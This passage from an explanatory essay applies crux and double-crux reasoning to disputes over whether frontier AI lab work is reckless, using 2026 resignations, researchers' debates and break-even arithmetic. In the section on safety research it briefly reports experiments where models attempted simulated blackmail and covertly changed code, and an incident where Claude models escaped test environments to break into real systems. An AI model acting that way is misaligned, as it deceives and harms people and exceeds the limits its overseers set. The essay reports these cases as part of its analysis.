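# Breaking Down Disputes over Reckless AI Research into Questions of Fact

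## Why people who agree about the danger disagree about the research

People who fear advanced artificial intelligence (AI) often disagree about which research on it is reckless. Some take jobs at the companies that build the most capable systems, hoping to make those systems safer. Others hold that nobody who understands the danger should work there. This disagreement became public in September 2026 at Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models. Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old British researcher, resigned on 8 September and left the industry after three years of training AI models, mostly at OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, and for the last four months at Anthropic. He wrote that neither company was acting responsibly, as Nolan reported in *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are “gambling with our lives”* (2026). Within a day Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's research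 on alignment, the problem of making AI do what people intend, replied publicly that Coxon was right about the danger. Hubinger put the chance that AI kills all humans within the next decade above 10%, according to Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026), but he kept his job.

The two men also agree on much else. Hubinger wrote that Anthropic was "trying its best" but had no plan yet for aligning superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than any person, and was not clearly on track to find one. In a second post, which Financial Express (2026) reproduced, he called the risk from present models low. He worried about superintelligence that arises from recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems do the research that produces stronger AI systems. Coxon likewise told CNN that current models carry no risk of extinction because they are not intelligent enough to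 outsmart people to that degree, according to International Business Times' *Former Anthropic Researcher Quits, Warning AI Builders Fear It Could Kill Us*. He did not accuse Anthropic of faking its safety work. In Axios' *Scoop* (2026), he said he had not seen the company compromise safety to outlast its competitors, but he feared that the pressure of a race would make it cut corners later.

Other insiders' estimates of the risk do not suggest that the people who leave are more frightened than those who stay. Coxon may have been more frightened than Hubinger, but he gave no percentage to compare with Hubinger's. Marcus Williams, who monitors AI agents at OpenAI, put the risk at 70% without stronger regulation or a joint slowdown, according to The Free Press Journal's *Meet Jacob Coxon* (2026). Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has spoken of a 25% chance that things go "really, really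 badly". Paul Christiano, who once led alignment work at OpenAI, expects people to lose control of superintelligence permanently if they build it without more robust alignment. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) reports that he joined OpenAI's board and its safety committee the day after Coxon resigned.

These numbers are rough, and they do not all measure the same thing. Hubinger's is about extinction within ten years, Williams's applies only if governments and companies do nothing new, and Amodei's covers outcomes short of extinction. The Next Web's *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* adds that a personal probability for an unprecedented event is not a measurement, and that many serious researchers put the figure far lower. A handful of people who made striking statements show that a person can hold a very high estimate and stay,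 but not whether more fearful researchers are more likely to resign on average. Hubinger's figure is not unusual. Nolan notes that in a 2022 survey of machine learning researchers by the research group AI Impacts, the typical respondent gave 5% to extinction or something similarly bad, and 10% when asked specifically about humanity losing control of advanced AI.

Coxon's own career is better evidence because it lets us compare the same person at two times. He was already worried about superintelligence while he worked at OpenAI, and a friend tried to talk him out of his line of research there because it could endanger the world, but he stayed. Hindustan Times' *The Anonymous Math Geek Who Quit Anthropic* reports that he assumed at the time that governments would coordinate a slowdown if one became necessary. Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic Exec Admits ‘We Do Not Yet Have A Plan’* reports that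 by September 2026 he had concluded that no lab could responsibly build AI that matches or surpasses people, however sincere its safety work, unless governments stepped in or the companies slowed down together. The models had also improved faster than he expected, so his fear had probably grown as well. But he no longer held the assumption about governments that had made his job acceptable to him.

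There is a simple reason why an estimate of danger leaves the choice of job open. The estimate describes the whole world, while the choice depends on what one person's work does to it. Suppose that two researchers at the same company each put the chance of catastrophe at 10% if they carry on working. The first believes the chance would rise to 10.1% if she left, because her work makes the company's models a little safer. The second believes it would fall to 9.9% if he left, because his work speeds up a race. (The figures are invented, and one person's real effect is likely to be far smaller.) What matters to each of them is the sign of

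p(catastrophe if I leave) − p(catastrophe if I stay),

which is positive for the first and negative for the second. The 10% that they share cancels out. It tells them that the matter is serious, since a person who thought catastrophe impossible would have no difference to make, but it does not tell them which way to go.

Samuel Marks, who leads an oversight team at Anthropic and shares the fear, gave this kind of reason for staying. He hopes his safety research there will lower the chance of extinction. Hubinger did not explain his choice in his reply to Coxon. The usual argument for carrying on is that stopping would give less careful competitors the lead, and The Next Web makes the natural inference that Hubinger considers this a good enough reason to stay.

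A person might hold some of Coxon's reasons whatever the forecasts showed. He called the race a gamble that "should not be launched from a private company's Slack", a claim about who has the right to take such a risk, and he told an interviewer that he had felt he could no longer be part of it. Disputes about reckless research mix convictions like these with beliefs about how the world works, and evidence can settle only the beliefs.

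### Safety research and capabilities research

Coxon and Hubinger both worked at a frontier lab, a company that trains the most capable AI models of its time. Much of the research at such a company is capabilities research, which makes models able to do more. Coxon specialised in pretraining, the first stage of building a model, in which engineers train it on massive amounts of text, images and code before tuning it for particular tasks. Safety research aims instead to reduce the harm models might do.

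Some safety researchers work on alignment, which is hard because developers cannot program a model's behaviour line by line as they would with ordinary software. They train it towards better behaviour instead, and Marks wrote that current methods can nudge a model but cannot robustly align it. Other safety researchers look for faults. Eastern Eye's *Why are companies unable to do anything* describes Petri, an Anthropic tool that automatically searches models for deception and other alignment failures. It also describes controlled experiments in which Anthropic's researchers saw leading models attempt simulated blackmail and covertly change code.

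A single project can be both safety research and capabilities research. Training a model to follow its users' intentions more faithfully is alignment work, but it also improves the company's product, and the income from that product helps pay for a stronger model. Executives at OpenAI and Anthropic have used this overlap to argue that safety and capability do not inherently conflict. They say their more powerful models seem to follow users' intentions better most of the time. Nolan points out that a more powerful model can also do more damage when it fails to do so.

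The overlap is greatest where companies want AI to do the safety research itself. Marks wrote that developers' plan, insofar as they have one, is to make AI systems good enough at alignment training to align their successors better than people can align today's models. A system with that skill would probably be good at AI research in general, so training it to align its successors would also bring closer the recursive self-improvement that Hubinger fears. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, has argued that people need more powerful AI to make later AI safe, but also that racing towards models that build improved versions of themselves is risky enough to justify binding rules on the pace of development.

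Safety tests can also cause harm. In July 2026 Anthropic disclosed three incidents in which Claude models reached the internet from test environments run by outside firms, then broke into real computer systems. Eastern Eye reports that the company had deliberately switched off the models' normal cybersecurity safeguards for the tests, and that mistakes in configuring the environments contributed. A critic could call these tests reckless as readily as they could a pretraining run.

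Calling a project "safety" or "capabilities" therefore does not settle whether it is reckless, and it did not for Coxon. While he worked on pretraining at OpenAI, he also co-authored research on interpretability, the study of how a model reaches its outputs internally. A week before he resigned from Anthropic, he moved from training models to making them safer, according to The Free Press Journal, but he said the new role did not lift his "feeling of impending doom". He objected to the race, and a safety researcher at Anthropic was still taking part in it.

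### Cruxes and double cruxes

A crux is a belief that would change a person's conclusion if it turned out to be false. Suppose a parent thinks middle school pupils should wear uniforms because uniforms make it harder for rich and poor children to judge one another by their clothes. If good evidence showed that uniforms had no such effect, the parent would drop the proposal, so this belief is a crux. The parent may also believe that uniforms look smart, but that belief is not a crux if the parent would still support uniforms after giving it up.

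Suppose a second parent opposes uniforms, doesn't believe that uniforms soften class distinctions, and would support them if that proved true. The two parents have a double crux, a question they disagree on whose answer could change either one's conclusion. The term also refers to the method of conversation in which two people look for such a question together.

The method and the uniforms example both come from the Center for Applied Rationality (CFAR), an American nonprofit that teaches reasoning skills in workshops. Its staff developed double crux for their own teaching and published accounts of it in 2016 and 2017. They described it as a folk recipe whose core was fairly settled but whose execution was still changing, and they named existential risk among the hard subjects it might help people discuss. In CFAR's account, two people who find a double crux have made progress even before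 they answer the question, because they now agree about what would settle their dispute. The two parents can look at how children in uniform treat one another instead of trading general opinions about uniforms.

Coxon and Hubinger both believe that AI could kill everyone, so that belief does not explain why they disagreed in September 2026 about whether to work at Anthropic. It is probably a crux for each of them. If Coxon came to think extinction impossible, he would lose his main reason for resigning, and Hubinger's work would lose much of its urgency. But it cannot be a double crux between them, because they do not disagree about it. Even if they settled on the same probability of extinction, they could still disagree about working at Anthropic.

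Five other questions are better candidates:

- Timelines are a person's estimates of when AI of a stated capability will arrive, and they determine how long anyone has to prepare.
- Alignment difficulty is how much work and time it would take to make very capable AI reliably do what people intend.
- Takeoff speed is how fast AI goes from roughly human ability to far beyond it, and so how much warning people would get on the way.
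- The counterfactual impact of one lab is the difference between what happens if that lab builds frontier models and what would have happened if it had not.
- The last candidate is whether safety progress needs frontier access, meaning the ability to study the most capable models, their training runs or the computing power behind them.

The public statements of that September touch on all of these, though some more clearly than others. On timelines, Coxon told *The Wall Street Journal* that things could be out of control by the end of 2027, while Hubinger spoke of the next decade. The two remarks are compatible, but someone who takes the earlier date seriously will see far less time for safety research to produce results. Both men fear recursive self-improvement, and that fear depends on takeoff speed. They also seem to hold similar views on how hard alignment is, since Hubinger says that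 nobody at Anthropic has a plan for superintelligence and Coxon thinks that trying to "speedrun alignment" would take extraordinary confidence that no better course exists.

They seem to disagree more about what one lab can change. Coxon says his former colleagues at Anthropic believe that no one else will act responsibly, so they must get there first. He thinks that joining the race on those terms is hubris. Frontier access is another possible point of disagreement. Joe Benton left Anthropic's safety team in late August for METR, a research organisation outside the labs that evaluates AI models. He also shares the fear, and later wrote that "we may not survive this", according to Hindustan Times. He and Marks could agree about the danger and still disagree about whether safety researchers can do as much at a place like METR as inside Anthropic.

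## Stating exactly what is being called reckless

Coxon was judging two companies when he wrote that neither OpenAI nor Anthropic was acting responsibly, whereas Hubinger's decision to stay at Anthropic was about one job. Someone could agree with both men by believing that Anthropic does more harm than good but that Hubinger does net good by working there. Before they look for cruxes, the two sides of a dispute therefore need to write out what they are judging, what they are comparing it with, and what would make it reckless.

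### What each side is judging

People apply the word "reckless" to a research area such as interpretability, a lab, one person's job, or a policy such as letting private companies build superintelligence at all. Deciding whether one of these is reckless does not settle whether the others are.

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith kept them apart when he explained his own career move. He had spent about seven years studying the risks of AI at Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation, and in November 2025 he left to help Anthropic design the document that describes how Claude should behave. In *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic* (2025), he judged that Anthropic was probably net positive. Frontier labs can do some good things that others cannot easily do, such as alignment research on the most capable models, and he expected Anthropic to do unusually many of them. He thought this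 outweighed the company's contribution to the race and to the speed of AI development, though he was less sure than he would have liked.

He then said that his decision to take the job did not depend on this verdict. He knew people doing safety work at institutions he considered much more likely to be harmful than Anthropic, and he thought they were right to be there. His verdict on policy was far harsher. Carlsmith gives a double-digit probability that the technology destroys humanity's entire future, and he holds that no private company should be in a position to impose such a risk on everyone alive. He wrote that nobody in a wiser and better coordinated world would let any of the present companies build superintelligence. But he did not conclude that Anthropic should shut down alone, because some of its competitors would continue regardless.

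One reader replied that Carlsmith's post read as a full justification for not working at Anthropic, even though he had concluded the opposite. That reaction is understandable, because his most alarming sentences are about the whole industry and what the world should permit, while his conclusion is about where he can be most useful. But the reader also found Carlsmith's answers to the objections weak, and another commenter thought the two simply weighed those objections differently.

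A clearer case of people talking past each other involves Joe Rogero, who works in communications at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit concerned with the dangers of superintelligence. In *So You Want to Work at a Frontier AI Lab*, published in June 2025, he said that he always answers no when engineers ask about such jobs. His advice is about where to work, because he expects a lab to put to commercial use any safety result that can make its models more capable. He supports many forms of alignment work, and he expects many of them to advance capabilities very little or not at all. A reader might still take him to be condemning alignment research, and he wrote in reply to one critic that the critic was attacking a position he did not hold. Someone could defend interpretability as a research area against him at length without contradicting anything he believes.

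### What the alternative is

The Hawaii State Legislature's *Commentary on §702-206*, the official explanation of how that state's criminal law treats recklessness, quotes the example of a surgeon who performs an operation he knows will very probably kill the patient. The surgeon is not reckless if he reasonably thinks the patient has no safer chance. If a safe pill existed, the same operation with the same odds would be indefensible.

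Carlsmith reasons about superintelligence in a similar way. He does not think better medicine or faster economic growth would justify the present risk, and the only viable justification he sees is that somebody else may build it anyway. So he rejects building superintelligence if the alternative is that nobody builds it, but he can still favour Anthropic's existence if the same race would happen without it. He warns that anyone who imagines the world without Anthropic must also imagine what its present staff would be doing instead, and some of them might be doing good safety work elsewhere. The reader who criticised his choice raised the same issue about him, suggesting that he could be highly effective as a lobbyist or diplomat working for an international treaty.

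Two reactions to a promise by Anthropic differ mainly in the alternative each critic had in mind. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, argued that the size of the risk depends on how people build AI as well as whether they build it, and promised that Anthropic would wait 14 days after training each new frontier model before using it for research on stronger ones. The forecaster Eli Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, called the promise non-negligible because his group's model suggests that keeping it would delay major automation milestones by a few weeks. The mathematician Olle Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, was nearly speechless at how inadequate it was. He compared Amodei to a driver in thick fog near the Grand Canyon who slows from 90 km/h to 85 when he should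 stop.

Lifland also wants AI research to pause as soon as possible, so the two critics agree on the better course. Lifland compared the promise with having no such promise and credited it with the delay it would add, while Häggström compared it with stopping.

### What would make it reckless

The *Model Penal Code*, which Hawaii and other American states have followed, defines acting recklessly as consciously disregarding a "substantial and unjustifiable risk". Disregarding the risk must also be a gross deviation from how a law-abiding person would behave in the same situation. This definition is useful for discussing AI research even without applying criminal law to it. A lab employee who shares Coxon's fear knows about the risk and can hardly call it insubstantial. The remaining dispute is over whether anything justifies it. According to the Hawaii commentary, no wording can settle that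 value judgment without begging the question, and the jury has to make it.

People in the AI dispute use at least three different standards for recklessness. Some call work reckless if it does more harm than good in expectation, meaning on average across the possible outcomes, weighted by their probability. Others call it reckless if it carries more risk than anyone should accept, even if stopping it would make matters slightly worse. A third group calls it reckless if it exposes people to risk they have not consented to bear. Carlsmith's verdict on Anthropic changes with the standard. He thinks the company does more good than harm in expectation. He also thinks that neither Anthropic nor anyone else has a plan that would reduce the risk to a level a prudent civilisation would accept, and that no private company should be imposing that risk. Two people who share those beliefs and agree on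 all the facts could still describe Anthropic differently, one as reckless and the other as worthwhile.

People who ask how much risk is acceptable also need to say what benefit they would accept it for. In one online exchange, a participant would accept about 0.1% existential risk to avoid a year's delay in powerful AI. Another objected that society would accept something nearer 0.01%. But the first participant's figure also counted the dangers of waiting, such as a shock that left AI more poorly governed than before. For the benefits of having AI a year sooner alone, that participant would accept only about 0.002%, a fiftieth of the original figure.

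### The break-even inequality

Expected harm is the easiest of these standards to quantify. Suppose a piece of work cuts the risk of catastrophe by *s* percentage points. Part of that cut might have happened anyway, because someone else would have made the same discovery or filled the same post. If *q* is the share that would not have happened otherwise, the work actually removes *q·s* points of risk.

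Suppose that the same work also brings dangerous AI forward by *t* months, perhaps because it improves a product whose income pays for the next model. Competitors might have caused some of that speed-up by themselves. If *r* is the share that would not have happened otherwise, the world really loses *r·t* months. Each lost month leaves less time to prepare, and if it adds *c* points of risk, the speed-up adds *r·t·c* points in all. The work therefore helps, on balance, if

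*q·s* > *r·t·c*.

The work neither helps nor harms when the two sides of the inequality are equal. Dividing both sides by *t·c* gives the break-even value of *r*, *q·s*/(*t·c*). The work does harm if the true *r* is higher.

An example with invented figures shows how *r*, the share of a speed-up that depends on the lab, can be a crux. Suppose a lab's safety work cuts risk by half a point (*s* = 0.5), and 60% of that cut depends on the lab (*q* = 0.6), so the lab removes 0.3 points. Suppose the work also brings dangerous AI forward by one month (*t* = 1), and each lost month adds one point of risk (*c* = 1). The break-even value of *r* is then 0.3. Someone who accepts the other figures should approve of the lab if they think rivals would have caused nearly all of the speed-up anyway, so that *r* is 0.1, but not if they think *r* is 0.6.

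If a lost month adds only 0.1 points of risk (*c* = 0.1) and everything else stays the same, the break-even *r* rises to 3. But *r* is a share, so it cannot exceed 1, and even at 1 the speed-up adds only 0.1 points of risk while the lab removes 0.3. *r* is therefore not a crux, because no discovery about it could change the verdict.

| *r* | Points of risk removed on balance if *c* = 1 | Points of risk removed on balance if *c* = 0.1 |
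|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| 0.3 | 0 | 0.27 |
| 0.6 | −0.30 | 0.24 |
| 1 | −0.70 | 0.20 |

Whether a question is a crux therefore depends on a person's answers to the other questions. Suppose two people both put *r* at 0.6, but one puts *c* at 1 and the other at 0.1. They will reach opposite verdicts on the lab. They might argue about *r* because it sounds central, but nothing they learned about it could change the second person's verdict. Their double crux is *c*, and the verdict changes at *c* = 0.5. The share *q* can also be irrelevant to a person's verdict. With *r* at 0.6 and *c* at 1, the break-even *q* is 1.2, so the first person would condemn the lab even if all of its safety results were impossible to get elsewhere.

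*c* is hard to estimate. *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?* (2022) observed that a great deal of research had gone into forecasting when powerful AI would arrive, and apparently much less into how the date of arrival changes the danger. Statements by people in the field give only loose hints. Amodei wrote in September 2026 that an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk if developers used it to advance alignment, according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*. If that meant halving a 25% risk in two years, *c* would be about 0.5. Lifland thinks that making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown. If removing the same 25 points took ten years at an even pace, *c* would be about 0.2, low enough to stop *r* from being a crux in the example above. But a person who started from a 70% risk would get nearly 0.6 from the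 same ten years, so someone can expect safety to take a long time and still think that each month matters a lot.

The inequality also shows how a harmful company could contain a good job. Suppose that a lab removes 0.3 points of risk and adds 0.5, and that a new safety researcher increases its safety results by a thousandth. If she also increases its speed-up by a thousandth, she does harm in proportion to the lab's. Carlsmith says one should expect this, as a first approximation, when joining a harmful institution. If she increases the speed-up by only a ten-thousandth, she removes 0.0003 points and adds 0.00005, so she does good on balance. Carlsmith thinks some safety researchers, including Hubinger, are in this position. Rogero doubts it, because he thinks most of the safety work labs do enables or excuses further scaling (building ever larger models). They could set aside the company's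 merits and look at what particular safety teams have contributed to its products.

### An argument conducted in numbers

Two commenters under Rogero's post attempted a calculation of this sort. The first, who favoured joining labs, wrote that the case against doing so fails if labs have even a 20% chance of producing aligned superintelligence. A motivated newcomer might raise that chance to 20.01%, which would be an incredible accomplishment for one person. The second commenter granted the 20% for the sake of argument and asked what would be lost in gaining the extra hundredth of a point. In this commenter's example, nonprofit researchers would have an 80% chance of solving the problem if they had enough time. If the newcomer also speeds up the lab, and the lost time lowers the nonprofits' chance by at least 0.0025 points, the newcomer has done net harm.

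The second commenter did not say where 0.0025 came from, but it follows if success by either group would be enough and the two chances are independent. The extra 0.01 points at the lab then matter only in the 20% of cases in which the nonprofits fail, so they raise the overall chance of success by 0.002 points. A loss of 0.0025 points at the nonprofits matters only in the 80% of cases in which the lab fails, so it lowers the overall chance by the same 0.002 points.

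In the inequality, *s* is 0.01 and *q* is 0.2, because the nonprofits would have succeeded anyway in the other 80% of cases. If losing a month adds one point of risk, bringing dangerous AI forward by 0.002 months, or about an hour and a half, cancels the newcomer's benefit. If losing a month adds a tenth of a point, it takes about 15 hours. The result is just as sensitive to the guess about nonprofits. Someone who gave them a 10% chance of success would value the newcomer's 0.01 points at 0.009 overall, four and a half times as much as the second commenter did.

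The first commenter replied that anyone could construct probabilities that made joining a lab harmful, but that realistic ones would not. The commenter added that people who advise against lab jobs should openly state their assumption that labs will fail at alignment and nonprofits can succeed. The second commenter accepted that this was the assumption and defended it by saying that labs only pretend to work on alignment. The first thought this was probably the main source of their disagreement, and the second agreed. They also disagreed about whether successful alignment work will look like ordinary machine learning, though the second commenter was much less confident about that.

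Neither of them gave evidence for the 20% or the 80%, and neither said they had changed their mind. The figures were still useful because they moved the discussion from a general question about careers to a narrower one about how seriously labs pursue alignment. An outsider can gather some evidence on that, such as how much computing power a lab gives its safety teams.

### What the inequality leaves out

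A person who thinks only about AI escaping human control will leave other dangers out of *s* and *c*. These include misuse, in which people use AI to do harm, and concentration of power, in which a small group uses AI to dominate everyone else. Carlsmith hopes his work on Claude's intended behaviour will help against power-seeking people as well as misaligned AI, which would make *s* larger. He also warns that restraining AI development could worsen extreme concentrations of power, which would offset part of the benefit of a delay.

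Delay can also leave people exposed for longer to dangers that AI might help to remove. *Differential technological development* presents an earlier break-even calculation. In its model, speeding up advanced AI by one year lowers the other risks by 0.16 percentage points, so the speed-up does net harm only if it raises the risk from AI by more than that. This is about 0.013 points a month, which is trivial beside a *c* of 1 but would reduce a *c* of 0.1 by more than a tenth. The model's figures imply a risk of about 5% from AI and 14% from everything else, and few people on either side of the dispute would accept that ranking. The inequality also leaves out the ordinary benefits of AI. Amodei began as a biologist looking for treatments for disease, and someone with his hopes would expect every month of delay to mean more deaths.

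Effects on regulation are harder to include. A lab that publishes evidence of danger and supports strict rules might slow every company at once, which would make its *t* negative. A lab that lobbies against rules, or whose safety staff reassure the public more than they should, might speed up the whole industry without training a larger model. Carlsmith lists supporting appropriate regulation among the good things labs are well placed to do. He also says he would plausibly push harder for regulation than Anthropic does. He published his reasons for joining the company partly so that nobody would take his working there as an endorsement of everything it does.

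## Finding the beliefs that would change each side's mind

After two people agree on what they are judging, they still have to find out which beliefs their verdicts depend on. People often hide these beliefs from each other in an argument, and sometimes from themselves. In *Double Crux*, a chapter of CFAR's handbook, Duncan Sabien points out that someone who wants to win has a reason to hide the belief that matters in a long list of others, so that the opponent wastes time on the wrong ones. In his procedure, both people instead tell each other which argument would most weaken their own position.

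### The procedure

The procedure has five steps, which are easiest to follow with an invented case. A lab has offered an engineer a job on its interpretability team, and her friend thinks taking the job would be reckless.

The first step is to find a disagreement. This can be a difference in degree, as when one person thinks something is 60% likely and the other 90%. Here, she thinks she should accept the job and he thinks she should not.

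The second step is to make the disagreement concrete. Sabien recommends defining terms, choosing a specific test case and talking about actions where possible. Two people debating whether someone should be more outgoing, for example, could ask whether he should have said hello to Steve in the office yesterday. The engineer and her friend might ask whether she should start at the lab in January or take a university post she has also been offered. Using numbers also helps. Sabien retells a story about Sherman Kent, a CIA officer in the 1950s, whose analysts had all agreed to write "serious possibility" in a report. Kent discovered that they had meant anything from 20% to 80%. Two people who both say that alignment is "hard" could differ just as much in what they mean.

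In the third step, each person lists their own cruxes and they compare the lists. They can also search together, each saying what would change their mind. The engineer writes that the team can study models nobody outside the lab can access, and that the lab will not use its findings to train stronger models. The friend writes that the lab will use the findings to train stronger models, and that her reputation will help it recruit other good engineers. He does not dispute her point about access, so that cannot be a double crux. But they disagree about how the lab will use the findings, and that question is on both lists, so it can be one.

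The fourth step is to test the candidate from both sides by turning it into an if-then statement and imagining each answer. They try "if the lab keeps the findings out of training, she should take the job, and if it does not, she should refuse". She imagines learning that the lab trains on the findings, and she would refuse. He imagines learning that the lab keeps them out of training, and notices that he still wants her to refuse because of the recruiting. The question is therefore a crux for her but not for him.

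So they repeat the search, which is the fifth step. She had never thought about recruiting, but she decides she would refuse the job if taking it drew several strong engineers into capabilities research. He decides he would drop his objection if both his worries proved unfounded. They can now agree on a better statement: she should take the job if and only if the lab keeps the findings out of training and her arrival draws nobody into capabilities research.

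Sabien counts agreement on such a statement as a win, even though the engineer and her friend still disagree about what the lab will do. They began by arguing about whether a job at a lab is reckless, and they can now ask team members what happened to their last few results and ask recent recruits why they joined.

The two may instead run out of time, or they may check a supposed crux and find that neither person's conclusion changes. Sabien regards even these results as progress. When a crux fails in this way, the person who held it at least learns that their conclusion depends on something else.

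### Arnold and Greenblatt on Anthropic's strategy

In 2025 Raymond Arnold, who helps run the discussion site LessWrong, used cruxes to criticise Anthropic's strategy. He set aside his complaints about whether the company deserved trust and argued with what he took to be its leaders' sincere view. As he understood it, they thought superintelligence would probably not be very hard to align and that dictatorships or rogue groups could well misuse powerful AI. They therefore wanted Anthropic to stay at the frontier, build AI of roughly human ability that could help with alignment research, and perhaps slow down briefly once it and its allies had a secure lead.

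Arnold replied that if solving alignment would take a pause of 10 to 30 years, everyone loses no matter who wins the race. He gave two main reasons to take this possibility seriously. First, some research problems need a few people to think deeply for a very long time, and more staff or better models do not shorten the work much. Second, researchers now fix each model's faults by trial and error, which could fail once AI begins to improve itself quickly. Arnold thought it at least 60% likely that alignment is this hard. But he argued that his readers did not need to share that estimate, because racing as Anthropic does would seem crazy even at 15%.

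Arnold had some evidence that 15% was a useful figure. An Anthropic employee had once agreed with him that a 15% chance of needing a pause of ten years or more would be a crux, but put the chance at about 5%. Arnold was pleased to have found a double crux, and admitted that at 5% he would not know how to weigh this danger against misuse. When Arnold wrote up the conversation, the employee stood by 2% to 5% for that exact claim, but might have given a much higher figure for the claim that alignment will in practice take some years of research on models stronger than today's. Asking only whether alignment will take years could therefore have missed the disagreement.

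Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at the safety nonprofit Redwood Research, also put the chance of needing such a long pause at about 5%. But he did not see why it was a crux. He said raising his estimate to 15%, or even 50%, would not really change his strategy.

Greenblatt compared two goals a campaigner could pursue, a pause of about a year and a pause of 20 years. The shorter pause meant devoting a year's worth of a company's resources to safety. A company could stop capabilities work entirely for a year, or it could devote half its computing power and researchers to safety for two years. He guessed, with very low confidence, that the risk would be about 40% with a token effort and 20% with a well-run pause of this kind. A 20-year pause might cut the risk further, but he thought it much harder to bring about, and he saw no alternative strategy by which Anthropic could make it likely enough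 to be the better goal.

Rough arithmetic suggests that even a large change in Arnold's probability might not alter this choice. The calculation assumes, in the long pause's favour, that a one-year pause achieves nothing if alignment needs decades and that a 20-year pause removes all the risk. With Greenblatt's figures and a 5% chance that alignment needs decades, the short pause lowers the risk by 20 percentage points and the long one by 40. A campaigner should then work for the short pause if the same effort would raise its chances by more than twice as much as it would raise the long pause's. The table gives results for higher probabilities that alignment needs decades, keeping the risk in all other cases at the level Greenblatt's figures imply.

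| Chance that alignment needs decades | Points of risk a one-year pause removes | Points of risk a 20-year pause removes | How many times easier the short pause must be to win |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 20 | 40 | 2.0 |
| 15% | 18 | 46 | 2.6 |
| 50% | 11 | 68 | 6.5 |
| 60% | 8 | 75 | 8.9 |

The probability matters, because the figure in the last column more than quadruples across the table. But someone who thinks a short pause is ten times easier to achieve than a long one would work for the short pause at every probability listed, including Arnold's own. Greenblatt did not say how much easier he thought it was. On this reasoning, evidence that alignment is harder than he thinks might not change his strategy, but evidence that governments would accept a 20-year pause could.

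Arnold conceded that his reasoning, as stated, was not very persuasive, and looked for the steps he had left out. He had assumed that a person at 15% might later learn enough to move to 90%, and so should avoid making a long pause harder to get before then. He thought Anthropic's public statements about racing made a pause harder to get, and that the company could achieve many of its goals without them. He had also been looking for a way to bring the risk down to about 5%, while Greenblatt was looking for the biggest reduction available. And he suspected he had not properly imagined what it would be like to believe 15%.

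Whether to aim for an acceptable level of risk or the largest available reduction is a question of standards, which no forecast will settle. The claim about public statements is factual, and Greenblatt disputed it. He replied that Anthropic was only a small part of what made a long pause unlikely, and that it could still change course later. The discussion had started with Arnold's question about alignment difficulty, but the two men now disagreed about how much difference one lab makes.

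Arnold had been asking how hard misalignment (AI pursuing goals its makers did not intend) might be to fix, but Greenblatt thought a more important crux in explaining the company's behaviour was whether its leaders considered misalignment the biggest problem. He guessed that the leaders who thought about misalignment put the risk at about a fifth of his own figure, and rated the danger from totalitarian regimes about twice as high as he did. If so, they rate the danger from totalitarian regimes, relative to misalignment, about ten times higher than he does.

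They came closer on another point. Arnold had argued that aligning superintelligence would take extreme philosophical skill, and that Anthropic's research culture had little patience for philosophy. Greenblatt said Arnold was combining two claims. He accepted the weaker claim, that experiments might not be enough without careful conceptual thinking and that Anthropic's leaders might do this thinking badly, and he counted that as a substantial mark against the company. He did not accept the stronger claim, that 10 to 30 years of such work would probably be necessary. Arnold agreed that he had been mixing the two somewhat. He was confident of the weaker claim and much less sure of the stronger, and added that help from AI might shorten the pause to between three and ten years.

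They did not reach a shared verdict on Anthropic. But the exchange showed that the 15% threshold was not a crux for Greenblatt, even though it had been one for another person who gave almost the same probability.

### Checking a proposed crux

The quickest way to check whether a belief is a crux is to ask what the person would do if it turned out to be false. Arnold, for example, thought the founding of Anthropic had probably brought powerful AI significantly closer, and he was still angry about it. But he said this was not a crux for whether the company's present strategy makes sense. Even if someone persuaded him that the founding had made no difference, he would still object to the strategy.

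People who answer this question should say how much their confidence in the belief would have to change. A decision can change at a probability well below 50%, just as most people would refuse to board a plane that had a 5% chance of crashing. Arnold asked people to consider what they would do if there were a 15% chance that alignment needs decades. He never asked them to believe that it probably does, so anyone who considered only whether the claim was true would have missed his point.

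A good answer describes something that other people could observe. For example, one of Arnold's readers, whose views were closer to those of an average Anthropic employee, did not think the kind of philosophy he recommended was much use for alignment. This reader said it would help change their mind if successful researchers used that style of thinking to produce important, concrete results in machine learning, such as a more efficient type of model.

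The next check is whether the crux merely restates the conclusion. Anyone who thinks a lab is reckless would change their mind on learning that it is not, so the conclusion always meets the definition of a crux, but it is useless as one. A restatement is harder to spot when the wording changes. Greenblatt doubted that aligning superintelligence would need extreme philosophical skill, because people "just" had to build an AI that was seriously aligned and more capable than they were, then let it take over the work. Arnold objected that whether anyone could build such an AI without that skill was the disagreement itself, and that a thing cannot be a crux for itself.

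Greenblatt would, however, take the need for philosophical skill much more seriously if he thought people had to align vastly superhuman AI themselves, without first handing the job to a more modest AI. Arnold accepted this as a crux for his claim about vastly superhuman AI, but not for his other claim, that even the more modest AI would be too hard to align without philosophy. He said he had not clearly separated the two claims until then.

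The third check is for beliefs that matter only in combination. In the invented case, the friend objected to the job for two reasons, either of which was enough. Neither was a crux alone, because he would still have objected after giving up one of them. Someone in this position who is asked about each reason separately can truthfully answer "no, that would not change my mind" every time and seem immovable, even though giving up both would change their mind. Asking about the reasons in pairs or groups can reveal this.

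This pattern is likely to be common in disputes about labs, because a defence of a lab can depend on several beliefs all being true. A defender might think a lab does good only if its safety work is useful, its rivals would have caused most of the speed-up anyway, and it will stop when its models become too dangerous. The defender believes all three but would turn against the lab if any one proved false, so each is a crux. A critic who rejects all three has no single crux, because dropping one objection would leave two others. One good piece of evidence could therefore move the defender, while this critic would need three, however open-minded they are. A critic has a single crux only if they accept two of the defender's beliefs and reject the third.

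### Views that rest on many weak reasons

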